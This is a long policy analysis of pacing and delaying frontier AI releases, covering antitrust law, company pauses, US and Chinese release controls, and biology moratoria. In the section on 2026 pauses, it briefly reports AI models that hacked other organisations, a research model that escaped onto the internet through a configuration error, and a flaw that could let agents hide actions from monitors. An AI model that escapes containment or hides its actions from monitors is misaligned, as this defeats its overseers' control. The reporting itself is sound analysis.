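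### Waivers, guidance and a legal duty to wait

Amodei wants the US government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI doesn't think it needs a waiver to talk about safety. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express) reports that by mid-September OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

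Both companies could be right, because rivals can discuss how to test a model without agreeing on when to launch it. The same three companies also cooperate in a way that doesn't require any of them to sell less. Since the spring, they have been sharing information about distillation by Chinese competitors, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

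*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) reviews the legal tools that could protect cooperation. Most would do more for shared research than for a joint delay.

| Legal tool | What it offers | Would it protect an agreement to delay releases? |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts apply the rule of reason to joint research, and damages can be limited to the actual loss | No, unless Congress amends it, because it excludes agreements that restrict output |
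| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An exemption for sharing information about cyber threats | No, because it covers only information |
| Guidance from antitrust regulators | A general statement of what they consider lawful | Partly, because customers and state governments could still sue |
| Business review by the Justice Department | The department's view of one specific plan | Partly, for the same reason |
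| A law requiring companies to wait | A duty that applies to every company it covers | Yes |

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had not published one by July, a delay aicentral complains about in *The “Safety” Cartel*. In September, the acting head of the department's antitrust division invited any frontier AI company with a concern to discuss it.

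Regulators have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulations at the same time, since the regulations could keep out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, also objects to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules. Their suspicion is reasonable, because if the leading companies choose the capability threshold for a delay, they could set it at a level that a rival is about to reach.

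Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. One doubted that regulators could legally excuse harm to competition on safety grounds, given the Supreme Court's ruling on the engineers.

A law that ordered companies to wait would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring. If the United States and China agreed on a delay and each wrote it into law, that would be much safer legally than a pact among companies. A president's encouragement would not be enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune from antitrust law just because officials knew about their price-fixing and tacitly approved of it.

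### GPT-2 and the start of staged release

A company can delay a release on its own without breaking antitrust law. OpenAI did so in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs of English. It announced the model in February but published only a small version, with 124 million parameters instead of the full 1.5 billion. The company feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

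By then a replica of the full-size model was already public. Two recent graduates of Brown University had published it in August. They built it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The feared flood of fake news didn't arrive, but this is poor evidence that the delay worked, since the model was probably too weak to do much harm.

The GPT-2 episode helped change how companies release models. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own servers and kept the weights private, and hosted access later became normal for leading American models. This let OpenAI watch for misuse and cut off abusers. It also gave the company something to sell, which probably helps explain why the practice lasted. OpenAI kept building larger models throughout, so GPT-2 was an example of holding back release rather than slowing development.

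### Pauses and a withheld release in 2026

In 2026 most of the interruptions came earlier, while companies were still training and testing their models. They began after the July incidents in which internal models hacked other organisations. Reinforcement learning, which appears several times in the table, is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for succeeding.

| Company | What stopped | Kind of restraint | How long |
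|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for customers | Development | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Development | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Testing and development | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning on frontier models, and their internal use | Development and internal deployment | 11 days |
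| OpenAI, autumn | GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Permanently, though GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months later |

OpenAI used the first pause to isolate its research systems better and to monitor them more closely. OpenAI had also seen early evidence that Astra might cross the highest cybersecurity threshold in its own safety rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company said the stricter standards had caused significant costs and delays to its research. Its new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. OpenAI started the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its own pause in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

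The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get onto the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in software it was using. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed on 1 October.

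Outsiders find it hard to judge whether such a pause was long enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

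OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work that summer, each to deal with incidents in its own systems. There is no public sign that either stopped because the other had, or that a third company followed them. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, but its rivals kept launching models that autumn.

### How company policies treat rivals

A company can also commit in advance to stopping when its models reach a certain level of danger. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for training and releasing models, in which it promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This condition resembles Amodei's view that democracies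 can slow down only by the amount of their lead, but Anthropic's American rivals are so close that it might seldom have enough of a lead to pause.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

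This clause makes some sense, because blocking requests for exploits protects fewer people once attackers can download an equally capable model with no filters. But the clause also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for others, and that developer might be Chinese. If a Chinese company published the weights of a dangerous model, OpenAI would have a reason to loosen its filters, even without any agreement between the two companies.

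In its charter, which Felstead quotes, OpenAI also promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI doesn't define a safety-conscious project or explain how to calculate that chance. Felstead adds that the arrangement could breach the Sherman Act if the rival accepted the help.

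### The letters of 2023 and 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Felstead writes that tens of thousands of people signed it and that no company paused, because none could be confident that the others would. Elon Musk signed it, then announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. The letter covered only training, so a company that complied could still have released any model it had already trained.

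Anthropic made a more specific offer in June 2026. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other, and it recognised that they would have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. The offer applies only to development. Anthropic has given up little so far, because nobody has built a system for checking companies in several countries.

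The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked Washington to back joint work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among those who signed. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company and predicted that AI may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it (text reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Nobody who signed promised to slow down or to withhold a model.

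### Amodei's three steps and the White House accord

The first step in Amodei's September essay is for each company to give independent evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company follows its own safety rules. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, he compares them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Musk replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this doesn't endorse any particular policy.

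Embedded evaluators wouldn't make a company delay a release, but they could help enforce a release rule, because they would be well placed to notice a company quietly giving a supposedly withheld model to favoured customers.

The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Holland & Knight give the example of a model that can break into software at a certain success rate. Its developer would have to complete specified safety checks before developing it further or deploying it, so the limit would apply to release as well as development. The companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* relays a report that the three companies are working on an industry standards body.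 Such a body would run much less legal risk if it only wrote tests than if it set launch dates.

The third step would bring in authoritarian governments, including China's. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper China Daily, which compared the proposal to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The complaint is fair if the second step comes first, because Chinese companies would then be joining a system of thresholds that their American competitors designed. By November Amodei was proposing principles for legislation, which could avoid the antitrust problem and remove the need for every company to volunteer.

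On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to meet regularly and set safety standards. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), each company also promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and make an independent board committee responsible for acting on the findings. The committee could presumably oppose a launch, but these controls include no waiting period or capability threshold. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism.

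### Chinese commitments and closed models

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, the Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside its American rivals OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody enforces the promise.

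In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed separate commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They pledged to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers and be more open about their safety work. Few leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by last year.

It is hard to find a Chinese company that has clearly held back a frontier model because it was dangerous. DeepSeek delayed the expected successor to its r1 model in 2025, but the Financial Times reported that August that trouble training on Huawei's chips had caused the delay. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed is also weak evidence of caution, because the company kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Max private in January 2025, when Chinese models were much less capable. Moonshot published Kimi K3 despite its weak safeguards.

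### Restraint that customers reward, and restraint they don't

Mark Zuckerberg doubts that companies need to coordinate. According to Clubic, he argues that they already have a strong incentive to correct dangerous behaviour, because customers won't buy a dangerous product. Most of the 2026 cases fit his argument. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to fix the problem when a research model escaped onto the internet, since escapes expose the company to blame and expense. It also had good commercial reasons not to sell a model that did things its users hadn't authorised, since that is a bad product.

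His argument is much weaker when a model does exactly what its users ask and some of them ask it to hack hospitals. The hospitals suffer most of the harm, and they may not be the developer's customers. The main case of a company holding back such a model in 2026 is Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had a filtered model of the same class on general sale after nine weeks.

Amodei writes in November that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it doesn't, or has little choice. When a company announces a delay, its rivals can't easily tell whether it is giving up a profitable launch or simply isn't ready.

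Relying on voluntary restraint for a 90-day wait is risky. The companies have paused for days or weeks to fix their own systems, and Anthropic has delayed a product to protect other people. Neither example shows that several companies would keep finished, profitable models off the market for three months while each suspected that another was about to launch. That would probably require a rule binding all of them.

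## How each government already controls releases

The United States and China already intervene in AI releases, each for its own reasons and without any agreement between them. The US government asks developers to let it examine closed models before launch, and in June it forced two models off the market for 18 days. China has reviewed chatbots since 2023, mainly for political content, and is now drafting controls on exporting its best models.

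### The June order and the secret framework

American developers were already giving the government early access before this year. According to the James Madison Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have offered CAISI their models for testing before release since 2024. On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a more formal process. The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out these steps:

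1. Officials build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer volunteers a model that it is still working on. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, decides whether the model is covered, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
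4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

None of these steps is compulsory. The order bars the use of this process to create a mandatory licence for releasing models, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not have created one without a statute authorising it. Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft would have made the review mandatory, and that a later one gave the government 90 days instead of 30.

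The 30 days also do little for hospitals because they run before the trusted partners get the model, when only the government can use it to look for flaws. Most of the patching would happen between the model's release to partners and its sale to everyone, and the order sets no minimum length for that period.

Officials finished the detailed framework by their deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the companies invited to the White House agreed to the arrangement and that the administration doesn't plan to publish it.

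Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define either condition. Several officials review each model, which has to stay in a high-security environment with a log of everyone who uses it. The framework also limits employees' access during the review. This probably means government employees, since the order calls for protection against insiders when agencies handle a model. If so, the developer can keep using the model internally as before.

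Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for the text of the US framework for reviewing AI models before release, as Allen explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found. It supplied a list of them instead, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes. One record is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners could get early access to a covered model. The government says it drew these partners from the companies' confidential customer lists, so it seems that the companies propose names and officials clear them. The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials began approving partners before the framework existed and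 continued afterwards.

### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) relays reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

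On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's. For the next four days these partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the public still could not use the filtered version, Fable 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter of 30 June in which Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models.

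MacCarthy and Schonander wrote two weeks later that the government was still restricting Mythos 5 to approved American users. The letter of 30 June had left no licence requirement in place, so either they were mistaken or the restriction had continued by informal agreement.

The legal basis for the June order is doubtful. Export law normally applies when someone sends a product or technical knowledge abroad, or shares that knowledge with a foreigner in the United States. Lutnick's letter treated answering a foreigner's request over the internet as an export. But the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers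 think officials had factual grounds to worry about those services, but know of no precedent for using the rule against every foreigner in the world.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Because Lutnick lifted it so soon, the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

### How GPT-5.6 became a limited release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. At the US government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was trying to reach general availability as fast as it could. Officials approved a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the planned date.

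The government published no order telling OpenAI to wait. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that it didn't need to, because OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its best product for two weeks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view by the day of the limited launch, so the complaint doesn't come only from Trump's opponents on the left. A real licence would come with a legal standard and a right of appeal. OpenAI had neither, but given Anthropic's experience, refusing to wait would have been reckless.

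Relying on pressure without published criteria also leaves room for favouritism, because officials could delay a release from a company they dislike and allow one from its competitor. This worry has some basis, since the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and the company was fighting the label in court. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable but wants published thresholds and time limits.

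A 12-day wait gives defenders little time to patch. In the hospital example, where half of the hospitals still exposed patch in each 30-day period, about 76% would still be exposed after 12 days.

### Why Chinese open models escape American review

The framework exempts Chinese open-weight models because it exempts all open models. Axios reports that it explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after their release. An American company that published its weights would presumably escape the review too, so the kind of release that is hardest to undo gets the least scrutiny. This could give a developer a reason to publish the weights of a model that the NSA might otherwise designate, though few companies would give away their best product to avoid a 30-day review.

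GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that in July the White House considered adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. More than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote to oppose restrictions. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration had taken no steps against the models by September, although it had restricted two American companies.

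A ban would have kept American businesses from using Kimi K3, but it would not have stopped an attacker who had a copy of the weights. Only a rule in the developer's own country can stop the developer from releasing them.

### Changes in Washington since September

The main change since September is the White House accord that six companies signed that month. It is still voluntary but now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. Nothing they agreed to that day requires a company to delay a launch.

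Binding rules may come from Congress, where Democrats won both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act bill to expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits when companies use AI to build better AI. The audit requirement concerns development rather than release. A separate plan from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, is much closer to a release rule because it would let the government halt the deployment of a catastrophically risky model. At state level, an Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier models from January 2028.

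### China's registration and security assessment

China's system is older and has firmer legal backing. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion must assess its security and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company files its test results and other documents with the regulator's provincial office, which examines them before the national office does. The regulator publishes a list of registered services.

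The assessment mostly tests the content of a model's answers. A February 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) quotes the regulator's demand that models follow "socialist values" and describes the rules as focused on China itself.

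A model that can take over a corporate network could still pass all of this. Under the 2024 standard, companies were supposed to pay attention to malware, biological weapons and AI that deceives people or copies itself, but the standard set no pass mark for any of them. In September 2025 Chinese standards officials published version 2.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of control and help with weapons in more detail. The framework is only guidance, so companies can launch models without meeting it. The measures also exempt companies that don't serve the public in mainland China, so a model sold only abroad needs no registration.

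MacCarthy thinks China could easily adapt this system to restrict models on safety grounds. He is probably right about the paperwork and the legal power to refuse. The testing would be harder to adapt, because officials who check answers about politics aren't equipped to run a 32-step simulated attack.

China's economic planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards for developers, and one of its officials said China intends to build security measures into the development process. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that a standards body has also begun drafting rules on how companies release open models.

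### Whether China's best models must stay closed

As of 4 December 2026, no published Chinese rule requires the most capable models to be closed. Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai in July to encourage open source, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), though he warned about AI's risks in the same speech. The evidence only partly supports MacCarthy's claim that China is moving towards requiring closed models.

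Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* examines a Reuters report that China's Ministry of Commerce met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access. According to the report, they discussed both closed and open models but had not decided what the limits would cover or whether to impose any.

On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of restricted exports, banning the export of six and requiring licences for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The bans would cover certain tools that generate malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, and models trained on what China classes as core data. AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence.

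A general-purpose model could also need a licence if it uses at least 10^26 computing operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a successor of the same size would meet the parameter threshold even if it was bad at hacking.

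The draft has two large gaps, however. Foreigners could still use a Chinese model through a website or an API, which lets other software connect to the model. Jincheng Tongda & Neal say the ministry plans automatic licences for open-source releases. If a company gets such a licence just by asking, Beijing would learn of the release, but the rule wouldn't delay it. The draft does not cover technology that is already public, so it wouldn't apply to the weights of Kimi K3.

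The catalogue is still a proposal. Comments closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called it one on 3 December. But since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting any listed technology, including by licensing a model's weights to someone abroad. It isn't clear whether this requirement covers posting weights for free download. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) calls the range of activities that companies must register "unsettled".

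Some companies have changed their releases before the rule is final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. These are the clearest cases so far of Chinese companies weakening a model because of what it could do, although it is hard to tell how much they were worried about attacks and how much about the ministry.

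Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can cut off its open models but isn't doing so. That seems the fairest reading of the draft.

### The two systems side by side

| | US review framework | US export order, 12–30 June | Chinese registration | Chinese draft export rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hacking ability above a secret threshold | A reported way around the safeguards | Offering an influential service to the Chinese public | Size, computing power, ranking, training data or sensitive use |
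| Who decides | NSA director, then several officials | Commerce Secretary | Cyberspace Administration | Ministry of Commerce |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding, on disputed grounds | Binding | Licences not yet in force, but registration is |
| Open weights | Excluded | Not covered | Covered only as part of a public service | Covered, with automatic licences planned |
| Foreign users | Unclear whether any can be trusted partners | Barred without a licence | Outside the rules | Free to use hosted models |
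| Transparency | Text withheld | Letter not published when issued | Rules and list of services public | Draft public, licensing details missing |

The American measures cover hosted models and the Chinese draft covers the transfer of weights, so each government is controlling the form of release that its own companies have mostly used. Together, the two sets of rules would cover much of the frontier, but an American company could still publish its weights without review, and a Chinese company could still sell hosted access to a dangerous model abroad without an export licence.

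### Whether this makes a joint rule easier

A joint delay would be easier to run now than a year ago. American officials have a process for judging models' hacking ability and approving early users, and they showed in June that they can get a model off the market almost at once. The executive order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. A joint delay would need similar measures. Beijing already registers AI services, and if the draft takes effect, Beijing will also have a legal checkpoint for the release of model weights.

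Each government could also use these controls to hold back releases in parallel, without having to trust the other. Washington could lengthen its review, for example, and Beijing could add a test for hacking ability.

But many of these controls were designed to keep technology from foreigners rather than to give defenders time. An export ban need not delay sales at home, and it denies the technology to the hospitals and banks abroad that a waiting period should help.

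The two governments also suspect each other. MacCarthy writes that American officials imposed controls partly because they feared that Chinese users would use American models to attack American infrastructure, and that Chinese leaders have the same fear in reverse. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry called its draft routine and not directed at any country. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, thinks that Beijing increasingly sees its models' hacking abilities as strategic assets. If he is right, Chinese officials may restrict foreign access to those abilities while keeping them for their own use, which a promise about public release wouldn't prevent.

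American secrecy makes the mistrust worse. In a stag hunt, each side needs evidence that the other is holding back, and Chinese officials can't get it from an American framework they aren't allowed to read. Before the September talks, Chinese state television asked why Washington didn't first publish its own system's scope and rules and open the system to outside audit. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the broader demand that its rules bind its own companies. The rules have certainly affected those companies, but the government has refused to publish them.

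Officials could publish more without revealing their tests. De Mooy points out that American export law long used public cut-offs for encryption and computer hardware while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The Chinese draft already has public thresholds, though parameter count is a poor guide to whether a model can hack into a hospital's computer systems.

A more basic obstacle is that the US government can't yet guarantee that its companies would wait. Its review is voluntary, and the one time it compelled a company to withdraw a model, it relied on a reading of export law that a court might reject. Unless Congress passes a law, an American negotiator could promise Beijing only that the government would ask its companies to wait.

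## Pauses agreed by scientists and companies in other fields

Asking scientists and companies to wait has sometimes worked, though an American negotiator who can promise only to ask doesn't have much to offer. Since 1974 biologists have several times stopped experiments that no law forbade, and in 2020 three technology companies stopped selling a product that American police wanted to buy. The pauses that stopped research resemble pacing, while those that stopped only the use or sale of something people already knew how to make resemble restraint in release.

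### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They could put the result, called recombinant DNA, into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied it as it multiplied. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, so a modified strain that escaped might spread genes for cancer or antibiotic resistance. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, gave up a plan to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli* after a colleague objected. In 1973 scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger, and Berg chaired the resulting committee.

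Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists worldwide to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked only for caution in a much larger group of experiments, which joined other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that waiting would postpone, and perhaps prevent, worthwhile work. They also proposed an international meeting early the next year, so everyone knew roughly when the question would be reconsidered.

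The 11 signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the technique other laboratories wanted to use, so other scientists had good evidence that the field's leaders were waiting too. A laboratory that went ahead in secret would have gained little, because scientists get credit for a result only by publishing it. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed". This claim can only be true of open science, because at about the same time the Soviet government was starting a secret programme to use the new genetics in weapons.

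The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the moratorium, which Time's *Doomsday* calls a stopgap, with rules. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger, for example by using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines applied to institutions that the NIH funded, and still prohibited some of the experiments that Berg's committee had singled out.

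The moratorium probably didn't prevent a disaster. Later experiments suggested most of the feared risks were small, and the NIH began to relax its rules within a few years. But the pause gave scientists time to write safety rules before hundreds of laboratories took up the technique. Once there was money to be made, scientists were under pressure to break those rules. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was competing with others to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA the NIH hadn't yet certified as safe. The team said it later destroyed the clones.

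### Research on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that often kills the people it infects but does not spread easily between them. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reports that in December the US government asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to publish only the main conclusions of the two studies.

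A month later, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* names Fouchier and Kawaoka among those who promoted the idea, along with Paul Keim, who chaired the board that had advised the government to keep the details secret. They modeled the pause partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium. Again, the leading researchers acted first. They also had a selfish reason to pause, since governments might otherwise have stopped the work for longer.

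The pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. The researchers wanted governments to review their safety policies in the meantime, and the governments were slow. After almost eight months, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka called for the pause to end in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*. It ended in January 2013, when Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues declared in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that the aims of the moratorium had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. Hualan Chen, who led flu research at a Chinese government institute in Harbin, also signed. Scientists in the United States still had to wait for their government's new policy.

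The pause covered new experiments but not the publication of earlier results. Keim's board changed its mind in March 2012, and by June both papers had appeared in full. Anyone with the skills and equipment could now learn from them how to make the virus, while the scientists who had created it were still refraining from work on it. The AI equivalent would be halting training while publishing the weights of the last model.

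The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories that summer. It stopped new funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers with existing grants to pause such work voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects, though the NIH later let around half of them continue. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with a special review of such proposals.

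This pause didn't depend on voluntary cooperation, because a laboratory that had lost its grant could hardly go on. But it bound only people who wanted American federal money, so private and foreign laboratories with other funding could continue. The new review didn't cover them either.

### Heritable genome editing

By 2015 a cheap tool called CRISPR had made it much easier to change the DNA of human embryos. Any change made at that stage passes to the person's descendants. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit on the subject in Washington. According to the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing*, the organisers wanted basic research to go ahead, including research on embryos, but said nobody should use the edited embryos to start a pregnancy. David Baltimore and Paul Berg, who had both signed the 1974 letter, were on the organising committee.

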